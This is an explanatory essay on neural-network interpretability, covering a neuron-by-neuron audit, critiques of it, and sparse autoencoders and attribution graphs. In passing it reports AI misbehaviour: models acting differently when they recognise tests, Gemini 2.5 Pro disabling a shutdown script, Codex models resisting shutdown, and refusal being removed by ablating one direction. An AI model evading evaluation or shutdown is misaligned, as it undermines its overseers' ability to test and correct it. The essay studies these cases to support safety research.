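Instead of superposition, Cammarata proposes what he calls recursive generalisation, in which a neuron starts with one job during training and then takes on related ones, as a branch grows smaller branches. In his example, a language model's neuron first detected the letters "iy", then the word "diy", and then the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". The letters and the phrase would seem unrelated to someone who saw only the finished neuron, but watching it through training would show the small steps between them.

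*Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, which Cammarata co-wrote in 2021, had already suggested the idea, but he had not yet watched neurons grow during training. He has since retrained InceptionV1 with its original architecture, which still produces messy deep layers, and followed the least legible neurons he could find. They too had grown into neighbouring territory.

The two theories differ on which features should share a neuron. Under superposition, features share a neuron because they rarely occur together, so "iy" could share one with almost any rare feature, such as volcanoes. Under recursive generalisation, a chain of small steps should connect the features that share a neuron. A researcher could test the theories by saving copies of a model throughout training, predicting from the early copies which meanings a neuron will acquire, and checking the predictions against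 the finished model. This would be more convincing than finding a chain afterwards, since someone looking for a chain can connect most pairs of words in a few steps.

Even if the theory is right, knowing how a neuron acquired several meanings doesn't separate them. The neuron adds the same column to the residual stream whether it fires on "iy" or "do it yourself", and only the strength differs. Either the rest of the model treats the two as similar, or it uses other neurons to tell them apart. Thezvi quotes Cammarata as answering that the meanings share a neuron because they are similar from the network's point of view. This may often be true, but we can only tell by looking at the later layers.

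### The audit of Qwen3-32B

Cammarata's main evidence about language models is a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, in which each pole of a neuron counts separately:

| Finding | Share of poles | Approximate number in the whole model |
|---|---|---|
| One main job, often with small related offshoots | about 90% | 2.9 million |
| Two related jobs | about 7% | 230,000 |
| Not yet understood | about 2–4% | 66,000–131,000 |

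The numbers in the last column are his percentages applied to all 3.3 million poles. He reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters, including Kimi K3, a large Chinese model. He says a technical companion paper will give the details.

Some neurons have very specific jobs, such as tracking the feeling of righteousness when a cheap purchase turns out to work better than the expensive alternative. Others seem to respond to a jumble until someone examines the text more closely. Thezvi quotes a case in which Cammarata looked at a neuron in a frontier model that fired mostly on "pr", but also on some Bengali and on web addresses in Base64, an encoding that makes text look like random characters. He thought he had finally found an arbitrary mixture. Then he decoded the addresses and found words containing "pr", and translating the Bengali led back to "pr" as well.

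Cammarata warns that the percentages depend on several thresholds, especially how weak an activation can be and still count. His Titanic neuron responds strongly to the ship and weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Suppose such a neuron is active on 10,000 tokens, with an activation of 10 on 50 tokens about the Titanic and 2 on the other 9,950. An auditor who looks at activations above half the maximum will see only the Titanic tokens, while one who looks at the top 1% of these tokens will see 100, half of them about something else.

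In this made-up case, the weak activations also add up to far more than the strong ones, 19,900 compared with 500, so almost 98% of the neuron's total output is unrelated to its apparent function. Cammarata thinks weak activations usually add related meanings and seldom make a neuron illegible. He also thinks a single score matters little, and included one only because early reviewers felt lost without a rough number. In the small samples he examined more closely, about 97% of the poles were not arbitrary mixtures, judging by their strong activations.

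The tool's errors can also make neurons look harder to interpret than they are. It first listed several "unrelated jobs" for the Titanic neuron, but many of these were cases where the next word was "boat". The tool looked only at the text before the token, so it missed this pattern.

### From 1.7% to 90%

News reports have often compared the audit's result with the 1.7% that Cammarata's 2023 project reached on GPT-2 XL by its most generous measure. Thezvi objects that the comparison is not like-for-like, because the model, the tools, the standard and the unit all changed. The new audit counts a neuron with one job at each pole as two successes, while the old system counted it as one neuron with two jobs. If 90% of poles have one main job and the two poles of a neuron are independent, only 81% of neurons have one main job at each pole.

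Hindustan Times reports that Cammarata went back to GPT-2 XL and now thinks that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons have one main meaning, with a sampling error of about four percentage points either way. This is a fairer comparison because the model is the same, so better architecture can't explain any of the rise from 1.7%. The rise must come from better tools and a different standard, and it matters a great deal which contributed more.

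The 2023 standard was demanding. GPT-4 wrote a description of a neuron, a model used it to predict the neuron's activations on new text, and the description scored well only if the predictions were close to the real activations. A person can decide that a neuron has one main meaning without testing whether that meaning predicts its activations. Running the 2023 test on the new descriptions would show how much of the improvement is real. Until then, the audit is best read as evidence that most neurons have a recognisable theme, which is still a big change from what many researchers believed.

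### How other researchers responded

Neel Nanda called the essay interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", IBTimes UK reports. He thinks it defines a neuron with one meaning too loosely, and several of its examples still look polysemantic to him. The essay gives some support to this criticism. Thezvi quotes Cammarata's advice to count even a neuron with two or three meanings as a single unit whose meanings belong together. Thezvi also quotes the claim that polysemanticity is often more a fact about the observer than about the neuron, because it only means that nobody has a good explanation yet.

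There is some truth in that claim, as the "pr" neuron shows, but it also makes the hypothesis hard to refute. If every neuron with a clear theme counts as support, and every neuron without one counts as a failure of the tools, no audit could count against the hypothesis. Cammarata does list other reasons why a neuron might look polysemantic, including bad learning and superposition itself. But the hypothesis lacks a rule, fixed before the audit, for when to attribute a neuron's apparent polysemanticity to one of those causes.

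Nanda's other objection is that a neuron can look harmless alone and matter only in combination with others, as in his example of pointed objects and socks. Head Topics reports his view that full understanding has to explain how neurons connect to form circuits. Cammarata agrees that researchers should study circuits and includes them in his proposed programme. But the audit counts individual neurons, so a high score could still leave many behaviours only partly understood. If researchers understood 97% of poles, and a behaviour depended on 50 of them picked at random, they would understand all 50 only about 22% of the time.

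Other reactions varied widely. Ball, who works at OpenAI, wrote that it might be one of the most important days in the history of deep learning, but he warned in a longer piece that Cammarata may be wrong about the finding or about what it means. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon predicted that people may remember it as a major moment in science. Leo Gao, who has worked on scaling up sparse autoencoders, was less impressed. Evžen Wybitul, a researcher quoted by thezvi, listed him among the interpretability researchers who thought the essay was merely fine.

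Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that advanced AI is likely to kill everyone, replied with a parable instead of accepting the essay's conclusions. Thezvi thinks Yudkowsky slightly lowered his estimate of that risk.

Some of the people involved also have a financial interest. Cammarata works for Goodfire, an interpretability company whose core product, Ember, is an interface that gives customers access to the insides of models, according to Longterm Wiki. The company was worth $1.25 billion in February 2026. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership, and that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. Goodfire gains if people believe that models can be read, and OpenAI's staff are not neutral judges of a company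 that their employer might buy. But the essay contradicts Cammarata's own best-known papers and argues against relying on sparse autoencoders, which Goodfire's team helped to develop, so it is less likely that he is simply promoting a product.

### Why the whole might be easier than a part

Researchers who worry about deception usually look for it directly. Cammarata suggests mapping the whole network first, because "deception" is a human label and the parts of the network that produce deceptive behaviour may not match that category. His other reason is that, as in his crossword comparison, understanding some neurons narrows down what their neighbours could be doing.

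Suppose the images that activate a neuron most strongly fit two descriptions, "V shapes" and "cats or cars". The first becomes more likely if researchers already know that the neuron's strongest inputs come from neurons that detect slanted edges, and the second if they come from neurons that detect fur and wheels. A researcher who studied only this neuron would have to guess. The same reasoning applies to the neurons it feeds into.

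The argument is stronger for MLP layers, where individual neurons can be meaningful, than for the whole model. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, Goodfire's chief technology officer, Dan Balsam, describes MLP layers as already fairly sparse and tractable, but he expects researchers to need other methods for attention and the residual stream. Even if Cammarata is right about neurons, superposition could be common in the residual stream, which has far fewer dimensions than the model has neurons. The toy networks that first showed superposition had a similar bottleneck. In that case, a map of every neuron would leave out much of how information travels between them.

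### Amodei's MRI for AI

Optimism about interpretability doesn't depend on each neuron having a single, clear meaning. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Amodei set out the goal of an "MRI for AI", a checkup with a high probability of finding a wide range of problems in a model, including tendencies to lie or seek power and weaknesses that let users trick it into ignoring its rules. He said he would bet strongly on reaching this within five to ten years, and Anthropic's target was for interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027. As early evidence, he described an exercise in which one team planted a flaw in a model and several other teams found it, some using interpretability tools.

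Amodei's checkup is less ambitious than a complete description of a network. A doctor can find a tumour on a scan without knowing what every cell in the body does. The checkup also can't guarantee that a network has no problems, since a scan that finds most problems can miss one.

His view of neurons was the opposite of Cammarata's. He described the vast majority of them as "an incoherent pastiche of many different words and concepts". He put his hopes in sparse autoencoders, which had found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized Anthropic model. He thought even a small model might contain a billion concepts or more. Qwen3-32B has 3.3 million poles, so a billion concepts would come to about 300 per pole.

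Both men could still be right if each neuron has one fairly broad role and the model represents most specific concepts by combining neurons. A neuron for bridges and another for San Francisco could together represent the Golden Gate Bridge, and 3.3 million poles form more than five trillion pairs. A description of every neuron would then list the broad roles, but researchers would still have to work out what the model represents by combining them.

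### The conjecture behind the optimism

Both kinds of optimism require that people can understand the concepts a model uses. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that interpretability needs at least the weak form of their Principle of Explanatory Optimism, which holds that people can understand most, though not all, of what is important to a model's behaviour. Reading a whole network neuron by neuron needs something close to the strong form, but Amodei's checkup could work with the weak form, provided people can understand the dangerous parts of the model.

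Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare the principle to the result that any general-purpose computer can simulate any other, given enough time and memory. Perhaps minds above some threshold can likewise explain one another. The comparison is suggestive, but simulating a model is much easier than understanding it. People can run a language model on a laptop without understanding how it works. The principle also applies only to intelligences within "some explanatory complexity class", and Ayonrinde and Jaburi leave the definition of that class to future work. Without a definition, a defender of the principle could dismiss any incomprehensible model as belonging to a different class.

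Cammarata's audit offers some support for the weak form. If people could not put into words what most neurons do, he should have found far more than 2–4% that he didn't understand. He also found that he could often make sense of a difficult neuron by trying to describe it without listing groups of nouns, which suggests that some concepts only seem alien because people use the wrong kind of description. But the audit could easily miss an alien concept that overlaps with a familiar one. If a neuron responds most strongly to ships and also tracks something that no human has a word for, an auditor would probably record only "ships".

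## The case for aiming at partial understanding

Some researchers think complete interpretation is the wrong goal, whether or not it is possible. Several pursued it and were disappointed, while others never thought it was a sensible way to study anything as complex as a language model.

### Judging a method by what it solves

Neel Nanda, one of the sceptics about Cammarata's essay, leads a team that used to aim at reverse-engineering whole networks. In late 2025 the team explained in Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* why it had given up that goal. It could not rule out that the goal was achievable, but progress had been slow. Sparse autoencoders still left errors that showed no sign of going away. Models had also begun to do much of their work through long written reasoning and tool use, which are harder to analyse than a single pass through the network. When researchers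 ablate one part of a model, other parts often compensate, so the experiment can mislead them about what that part normally does.

The team now starts with a goal that would help make advanced AI safe, which it calls a North Star. It then chooses a proxy task, a test on current models where success would be real evidence of progress towards the goal:

| Goal | Proxy task |
|---|---|
| Stop future models from acting differently when tested | Suppress a current model's awareness of tests |
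| Find hidden goals in future models | Train a model to have a known goal and see whether researchers who don't know it can find it |
| Detect deception in future models | Detect lies that current models tell unprompted, for example about having faked tests |
| Keep a model from learning a misleading cue that developers can't remove from its data | Train on data where every example contains the cue, and stop the model learning it without changing the data |

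Researchers try the simplest methods first, such as rewording the prompt or reading the model's written reasoning, and build something more elaborate only if these fail. They can still explore out of curiosity, but the team suggests stopping after about two weeks to look for a task that would confirm what they think they have found.

The team's main example is Anthropic's work on its model Claude Sonnet 4.5. On Anthropic's usual alignment tests, the model's rate of misaligned behaviour unexpectedly fell to 0%. It had become much better at recognising tests, and it behaved well when it recognised one. Anthropic's researchers responded with a steering vector, which is added to or subtracted from a model's activations to change its behaviour. To make one, researchers can run the model on a prompt that resembles a test and one that doesn't, then take the difference between the activations. For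 example, if the activations are (3, 1) and (1, 1), the vector is (2, 0), and subtracting it turns a state of (5, 4) into (3, 4). With the real vector subtracted, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved in roughly 8% of cases. The best vector came from a single pair of prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better.

The researchers managed this with a very incomplete understanding of the model, but the gaps in that understanding also make the 8% harder to interpret. The vector might include part of the model's representation of misbehaviour as well as its awareness of tests. Subtracting it could then have caused misbehaviour that would not otherwise have occurred. Google DeepMind raises this possibility but thinks it unlikely. Ruling it out would require a better account of what the vector does, so answering a practical question can require studying the model's mechanisms.

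Other questions can be answered without looking inside the model. Nanda's team investigated why Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. The model's written reasoning suggested that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When the researchers told it that shutdown came first, it always complied. Palisade Research later found that some Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even with this instruction, so an explanation that holds for one model may fail for another.

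A proxy task can also mislead. The team gives the example of a lie detector that only catches a model when it writes "I should lie now". Such a detector could do very well on a benchmark and still miss real strategic deception.

The strategy depends partly on what networks are like inside. The team thinks they contain some legible structure, which drives the main features of their behaviour, and a long tail of messy heuristics that also help performance. Interpretability's successes have been with the legible structure, and the team is willing to leave the heuristics unexplained. This is reasonable if dangerous behaviour comes from the legible part. A long-term plan to deceive developers might come from there, since it would have to guide many different actions consistently, but a bizarre response to one rare prompt might come from the heuristics.

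A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objected that asking for a foreseeable payoff steers people away from important science, since Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world. Another replied that the vast majority of progress comes from more modest steps. Nanda's team agrees that some researchers should keep following their curiosity, and claims only that the next researcher would probably do more good with a pragmatic approach. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* estimates that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time researchers work on the pragmatic agenda. The podcast host Wiblin estimates that the whole field has hundreds of people, so pragmatic work is not yet crowding out everything else.

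### Studying a model from the top down

Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) argue in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* that researchers should begin with a language model's large-scale patterns, because the model is a complex system with a huge number of parts that each influence many others weakly. Similarly, meteorologists don't predict the weather by following every molecule, and psychologists don't explain a decision by measuring what each nerve cell contributed to it.

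They also argue that a one-paragraph explanation of an advanced model would have to compress it a billionfold, because the weights take up terabytes and a paragraph takes up less than a kilobyte. If that were possible, developers could probably have built a much smaller model in the first place. This is a good argument against explaining everything a model does in a paragraph, but few researchers hope to do that, and a model's size doesn't rule out a short explanation of one behaviour.

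Hendrycks and Hiscott add that compression loses unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones. But the top-down approach they prefer also compresses, so the objection applies equally to it.

That approach is representation engineering, which studies patterns of activity across many neurons. Researchers look for a pattern that corresponds to honesty, for example, and then strengthen or weaken it. This is close to what Anthropic did with Sonnet 4.5, so the top-down and pragmatic camps often use the same tools. Hendrycks and Hiscott report that the method has made models more honest and harder to attack. They also point out that models often keep most of their behaviour when researchers remove entire layers, and take this as evidence that single components reveal little. However, a system can keep working without a part whose job engineers can describe, as a twin-engine airliner does when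 one engine is off.

The comparison with weather has another weakness, which *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (Lillicrap and Kording, 2019) identified in a similar argument about brains. Physicists can describe a gas by its temperature and pressure because its atoms are interchangeable and their history soon stops mattering. Each nerve cell, however, may be unique and may carry the effects of experiences going back to birth. A model's neurons aren't interchangeable either, since each has its own weights. Whether a given behaviour has a simple high-level description is therefore an empirical question. Refusal seems to have one, because researchers could make models comply with harmful requests by ablating a single direction. *The limited upside of interpretability* suggests that such coarse accounts might predict behaviour well even in unfamiliar situations, but only for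 a limited range of behaviours.

### Understanding the recipe

Lillicrap and Kording would rather study how networks learn. A researcher needs fewer than 100 lines of code to define a network that learns to recognise objects, and students can understand every line. The trained network is much harder to understand, and Lillicrap and Kording suspect that much of what it has learned has no compact description.

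They explain the idea with games. There are 255,168 possible games of tic-tac-toe, but a player who follows three rules will never lose. Nobody knows a comparable set of rules for Go. Go has 10¹⁶⁰⁰ possible games even if we count only reasonably likely ones, with 800 moves and 100 options at each, and a rule that excluded half would leave about 10¹⁵⁹⁹·⁷. Playing Go well seems to take a vast number of rules, and any short list leaves out much that matters.

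Everyday knowledge may be similar. No general rule tells us that clowns often hold balloons, just as none tells us where a footballer was born. When Lillicrap and Kording wrote, researchers could not readily compress networks trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, below about 100,000 adjustable numbers. People could not make sense of the compressed networks either.

The recipe for a network is much shorter. It consists of the architecture, the objective (the score that training tries to improve) and the learning rule, which together fit in a few pages. *Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of the Visual System* (2020) points out that the training data also shapes the result and isn't compact. Lillicrap and Kording agree, and treat the data as the part that nobody can usefully summarise. Neither paper rules out finding a shorter description of trained networks.

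The recipe, meaning the architecture, objective and learning rule, leaves a lot unexplained about any particular model. Suppose developers train two models in the same way from different random starting weights, and only one lies about having tested its code. The recipe can't explain the difference because it is the same for both. If the developers also had the data, the starting weights and every other random choice made in training, they could recreate the lying model exactly, but this would only give them another complete record of it.

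Knowing how a model was trained also doesn't tell us what method it has learned. For example, the training setup for modular addition doesn't specify that the network will use Fourier transforms. Keller and Eisenmann (2026) note in *Understanding Large Language Models* that people have failed to predict many kinds of capabilities from a model's objective, data and architecture.

The training recipe is better at explaining tendencies that many models share. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) attribute flattery and the exploitation of flawed reward signals mainly to post-training, the later stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. This helps developers design the next model, but to decide whether to release the current one, they also need to know what its training produced.

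### The double-standard argument

The position paper *Stop Demanding Mechanistic Understanding of AI That We Have Never Achieved* argues that people hold AI to a standard they apply to nothing else of comparable complexity. Employers give people responsible jobs based on how they behave, without scanning their brains. Doctors prescribe lithium and give anaesthetics without fully understanding how either works.

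The paper proposes judging every interpretability method by how well it predicts a model's behaviour, including in unfamiliar conditions. In a pilot on Gemma-2-2B-IT, a small Google model, a simple classifier using the model's activations did no better than chance on unfamiliar data. Its Brier score, a measure of forecasting error, was 0.501, compared with 0.104 for predictions based on the model's behaviour. The result shows that evidence from inside a model isn't automatically more reliable. But the pilot used two sets of factual questions, so it doesn't test whether behaviour would reveal something a model was hiding.

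The comparison with drugs and people also leaves out that we have evidence about them that we lack about a new model. Surgeons have used anaesthetics since the 1840s, and psychiatrists have used lithium since 1949. Patients' bodies work in similar ways, so earlier patients' responses are a good guide to how the next one will respond. Doctors also watch for problems. An anaesthetist stays with the patient throughout an operation, and people who take lithium have regular blood tests.

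People in responsible jobs share a biology too. An examiner who has just met a trainee pilot knows that the trainee needs sleep and almost certainly doesn't want to crash. The examiner also knows how thousands of people flew after passing the same test.

Tests designed for people may not measure the same thing in a model. Keller and Eisenmann describe a task in which someone finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate", and the model passes if it predicts that this person will be mistaken about what is inside. GPT-3.5 passed, but it failed some versions in which the popcorn was visible through a transparent bag. An examiner would assume that a person who passed the first version could also pass the second.

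The argument is stronger for a model already in wide use. All its copies share the same weights, so together they can build up a record of more conversations in a week than a person has in a lifetime. This record is good evidence of how the model will handle similar requests. It is weaker evidence about new kinds of task, or about the model that replaces it a year later. A record from tests alone is weaker still, because a model may behave better when it is being tested, as Sonnet 4.5 did. People also behave better when watched, but employers have long experience of how much better.

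The double-standard argument therefore refutes the view that trust always requires a complete understanding of the mechanism, but it doesn't show that developers can trust a new model on the same terms as a drug or a pilot.

### Absence and guarantees

Everyone discussed here accepts the complete record of a model, since it already exists. The table gives their position on the other three grades:

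| Approach | Complete description | Complete mechanism | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pragmatic | No longer the main aim | No longer the main aim | Nanda sees no realistic route to one |
| Top-down | Only of large-scale patterns | No | No, but tests and training for specific safety properties |
| Recipe | Only of the training procedure | Only of how networks learn | No |
| Double standard | Unnecessary | Unnecessary | No, but predictions that researchers can score |

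Lillicrap and Kording suggest mapping the brain's large-scale anatomy and recurring wiring patterns instead of every learned connection.

The main reply to all four is that some safety questions seem to need more than partial understanding. Barez and colleagues point out that testing a model's behaviour can show that it has a capability but not that it lacks one. Suppose a model does something harmful in one conversation out of every ten million. A test of a million conversations would have about a 90% chance of missing it. If the model then had 100 million conversations a day, it would do this about ten times daily. Testing is even less useful if the behaviour appears only after a secret phrase that the testers don't know.

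Partial methods can sometimes find what standard tests miss. Researchers have trained models to behave deceptively in ways these tests didn't reveal, and then detected the deception from the models' activations. But if a detector finds nothing, the behaviour may still be there in a form it can't detect. Barez and colleagues therefore recommend ambitious interpretability to anyone whose main goal is a long-term guarantee that harmful behaviour is absent. Nanda accepts that his approach won't provide such a guarantee. In a podcast quoted in *Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*, he said he didn't see "a realistic world" in which researchers understood enough to give robust guarantees.

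If he is right, insisting on a guarantee means never using these models. Barez and colleagues also report the view that partial understanding and strong safeguards may be enough for ordinary services, but they make an exception for high-stakes uses.

We can sometimes guarantee that a model won't do something without interpreting the model. For example, a model with no network connection can't send an email, whatever its neurons do. Deception is much harder to rule out this way, because a model can deceive people using the same words it needs for honest work.

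Developers can also try to keep a dangerous ability from forming. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers filtered knowledge relevant to biological threats out of the training data for models with 6.9 billion weights. The models still resisted acquiring the ability after 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of material about biological threats. But a model could still look up what it had never learned, and filtering only works against dangers that developers can identify in advance.

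## What learned features and circuit tracing decode, and what they leave out

The arguments for full interpretation and for settling for less both depend on how much researchers can already decode. Cammarata's audit described neurons one at a time, but most work since 2023 has looked for features spread across many neurons, mainly using sparse autoencoders.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

Researchers train a sparse autoencoder on the activations of the model they want to study. Its encoder multiplies an activation vector x by a matrix and applies ReLU, which gives a list f with one number for every feature in the dictionary. Most of these numbers are zero, so researchers call the list a sparse code. The decoder multiplies the code by a second matrix, whose columns are the features' directions, to produce an approximation x̂ of the original vector:

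$$
f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e x + b_e), \qquad \hat{x} = W_d f + b_d
$$

Training adjusts the matrices and the biases to make this loss as small as possible:

$$
L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i
$$

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the original vector and the approximation. The second is a penalty on the sum of the code's entries, weighted by λ. Researchers also fix the length of the decoder's columns, because training could otherwise reduce the penalty by shrinking the code and lengthening the columns to compensate.

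The example of three colours stored in two neurons shows what the penalty does. Suppose the autoencoder uses the directions for red, green and blue in both its encoder and its decoder, with no biases and λ = 0.1. Given the activations (1/3, 0), the encoder computes 1/3, −1/6 and −1/6, and ReLU turns these into the code (1/3, 0, 0), a dark red. The decoder returns (1/3, 0), so the error is zero and the loss is 0.1 × 1/3, about 0.03. The code for salmon pink, (1, 2/3, 2/3), also decodes to (1/3, 0), but its loss is 0.1 × 7/3, about 0.23. Training therefore favours dark red, and the autoencoder will be wrong whenever the colour was salmon pink.

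The penalty also makes the autoencoder understate every active feature. Lowering red's value from 0.333 to 0.283, for example, raises the error by 0.0025 but reduces the penalty by 0.005, so training favors the lower value. Many newer versions drop the penalty and instead keep only the largest few dozen entries of the code.

### Millions of features, and the ones nobody has found

In May 2024 Anthropic trained sparse autoencoders with up to 34 million features on one layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures, and when researchers forced it to a high value, the model described itself as the bridge. A month later OpenAI published a sparse autoencoder with 16 million features for GPT-4. Increasing the number of features has since become less of a goal. In March 2025 Google DeepMind made sparse autoencoders a lower priority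 after disappointing results on practical tasks. They were worse at detecting harmful intent than linear probes, which are simpler tools that researchers train on labelled examples to detect one concept. The method is still developing, however, and Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) introduced a "turn-averaged" version in June 2026.

About two-thirds of the entries in the 34-million-entry dictionary never activated on a sample of ten million tokens. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah counted 13 million resolved features and argued that these were only a small part of what the model represents. The dictionary had features for some of San Francisco's neighbourhoods, but Claude could also answer questions about small coffee shops and street intersections. If each neighbourhood contains at least a hundred such places, the model may have a hundred times as many features, or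 more than a billion. This is the argument behind his remark about "dark matter".

Rare features are hard to find because an autoencoder has to see them many times. If a particular coffee shop comes up once in ten billion tokens and the autoencoder needs a thousand examples, it would have to train on ten trillion tokens, about as many as developers use to train a large language model. Olah thought most rare features matter less because they are seldom active, and he left open whether a much more efficient method could reach them. His estimate assumes a separate feature for each place. If the model combines broader features instead, the dictionary is more complete than it looks.

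### What the reconstruction loses

Researchers can measure how much reconstruction error harms a model by putting the autoencoder's output back into the model and letting it continue. When OpenAI did this with GPT-4, it performed about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. A common measure, loss recovered, can make a gap like this look small because it compares the damage from using the reconstruction with the damage from setting the activations to zero. If a model's prediction loss rises from 2.0 to 2.25 with the reconstruction and to 10 with the activations set to zero, the reconstruction has recovered about 97% of the loss. But according to an early scaling law, lowering the loss from 2.25 to 2.0, or about 11%, would take ten times the computing power.

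A feature in the dictionary may not match its label. Researchers usually check a label by reading passages where the feature is active, which shows whether the concept is present in those passages but not how often the feature misses it elsewhere. A feature labeled "brain science" could miss half of all passages on the subject and still pass this check. Anthropic tested for such misses by having Claude rate how relevant each of four concepts was to 160,000 snippets of text. The Golden Gate Bridge appeared too rarely to measure. The features for the other three concepts did not fit their labels perfectly, and there was some evidence that several features together covered each broad topic.

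One reason for such gaps is absorption, which Barez and colleagues list among the known failures of sparse autoencoders. Suppose a dictionary has one feature for words that begin with S and another for the word "short". Both should be active when "short" appears. But fewer features are active if the "short" feature's direction also includes the S direction and the general feature stays off. The general feature then appears to detect words that begin with S reliably, but it misses some common ones.

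The list of features also depends on the size of the dictionary. When Bricken and colleagues enlarged the dictionary for a small language model, one feature for Base64 text split into three, which responded mainly to letters, to digits and to encoded ordinary text. The list also depends on the random numbers used to start training. In 2025, Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained dictionaries of 131,000 features on the same layer of Llama 3 8B with the same data, and found that only about 30% of the features were shared between runs. Two teams could therefore each describe every feature they found in the same model and produce mostly different lists. Both lists could be useful, just as it can be useful to divide a country into counties or into postcodes, but neither would be the definitive list of the model's parts.

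Dictionaries this large are impractical to check by hand, so researchers rely on automated scores. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested whether such scores can distinguish a trained model from one that has learned nothing. They took Pythia models, an open family with between 70 million and 6.9 billion weights, and replaced the trained weights with random numbers of the same average and spread. They trained sparse autoencoders on both kinds of model and sampled 100 features from each autoencoder. A Llama model described each feature, then used the description to judge whether the words highlighted in a passage were the right ones. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. The scores fell close to chance only in a control where every token got a new random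 vector each time it appeared.

A likely explanation is that a network with random weights still responds consistently to each token. An autoencoder can therefore find a feature for the word "serendipitous" in a network that has learned nothing about its meaning, and the description of that feature will be accurate. Heap and colleagues did find a difference between trained and random networks when they used entropy to measure how widely each feature's activations were spread across tokens. Entropy is 0 bits for a feature that fires on a single token and 3 bits for one that fires equally on eight. It rose in the later layers of trained models, as expected if features there are more abstract, but not in those of random ones. The features of trained models are therefore not just artefacts, but a high average score is weak evidence that a dictionary has captured what a model learned.

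### Curved representations

A sparse autoencoder looks for directions, but models represent some things as points along a curve. Language models arrange the months of the year in a loop, for example. Suppose January is at (1, 0), April at (0, 1), July at (−1, 0) and October at (0, −1). Moving the activations in a straight line from January to July takes them through (0, 0), which doesn't represent any month. Moving them around the circle through April takes them through February to June in order.

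Goodfire's *The World Inside Neural Networks* describes an experiment on a small model that predicts the next image of a car in a valley. The activations for the car's different positions formed a curved string. When researchers moved the activations along the string, the car in the predicted image moved smoothly over the hill. When they moved them in a straight line between two positions, the image became garbled or the car jumped to another place.

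The company also found a curve in a language model that arranges words by how well they rhyme with "-ore", from "door" through "car" to "wire". A sparse autoencoder split this curve into 23 features. Their automatic labels include words beginning with "Port", the word "Horde" in fantasy games, parties in a legal case and the sides of triangles, but none mentions rhyme. Goodfire presents this as one example and left the method that found the curve for a later post, so it is hard to tell how often sparse autoencoders split up a simpler pattern like this.

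Existing methods may still work if features lie on curves. Olah separates the claim that features are one-dimensional from the claim that they add and scale like vectors, which researchers had often conflated. A circle of months can satisfy the second claim without the first, if January moves from (1, 0) to (2, 0) as it gets stronger and other features add to it as usual. He thinks most interpretability work could then continue with little change. But counting features would be harder, because a circle contains infinitely many directions. A dictionary could accurately describe the calendar with twelve features, 365 features or two coordinates.

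### Attribution graphs

A list of active features doesn't explain how they produce an answer. In March 2025 Anthropic published two papers on attribution graphs. Willison (2025) describes these graphs as tracing the intermediate steps between a prompt and a response.

To make a graph, researchers first train a substitute for the model's MLP layers, called a cross-layer transcoder. It is similar to a sparse autoencoder, but it reads the residual stream at one layer and predicts what the MLP layers from that point on will add, instead of reconstructing its input. The model with this substitute in place is called the replacement model. The substitute for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features.

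The replacement model is a rough copy of the original. In tests on a smaller, 18-layer model, its predicted next token matched the original's only about half the time. For each prompt, researchers therefore add error nodes, which hold the difference between the MLP layers' actual output and the output predicted from the features. They also copy two things from the original model: the attention patterns, which set how much each head draws on each earlier token, and the factors that rescale the stream. With these corrections, the replacement model's output exactly matches the original's, but only for that prompt.

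Each feature's input is now a sum of contributions from tokens, earlier features and error nodes. Suppose a feature has an activation of 2 and adds (1, ½) to the stream for each unit of activation, and a later feature reads the stream with weights (3, −2). The first feature therefore contributes 2 × (3 × 1 − 2 × ½) = 4. If the later feature's total input is 5, the remaining 1 comes from other sources, which may include error nodes. Researchers draw an arrow for each large contribution, discard the small ones and group features with similar meanings.

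Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answers "Austin" when asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to promote "Austin". The graph also shows a direct path from Dallas to Austin. To test the route through Texas, researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones in the original model, and the answer changed to "Sacramento". A model that had only memorised a link between Dallas and Austin would not have changed its answer in this way.

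The error nodes show how much of such an account is missing. The LessWrong post *automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting* reports that, in simplified graphs of questions about capitals, an average of 83% of the input to the parts of a graph came from features or tokens instead of error nodes. But only 53% of the prompt's influence on the answer travelled entirely through features. A path of three steps that each avoid errors 83% of the time avoids them altogether only 57% of the time, so the gap is about what one would expect from errors adding up, and longer chains of reasoning would lose more.

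Anthropic's researchers said the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published came from that quarter. Reading a graph took a few hours, even for a prompt of a few dozen words. The method in the LessWrong post automates part of this work by running varied prompts and grouping features that respond in the same way.

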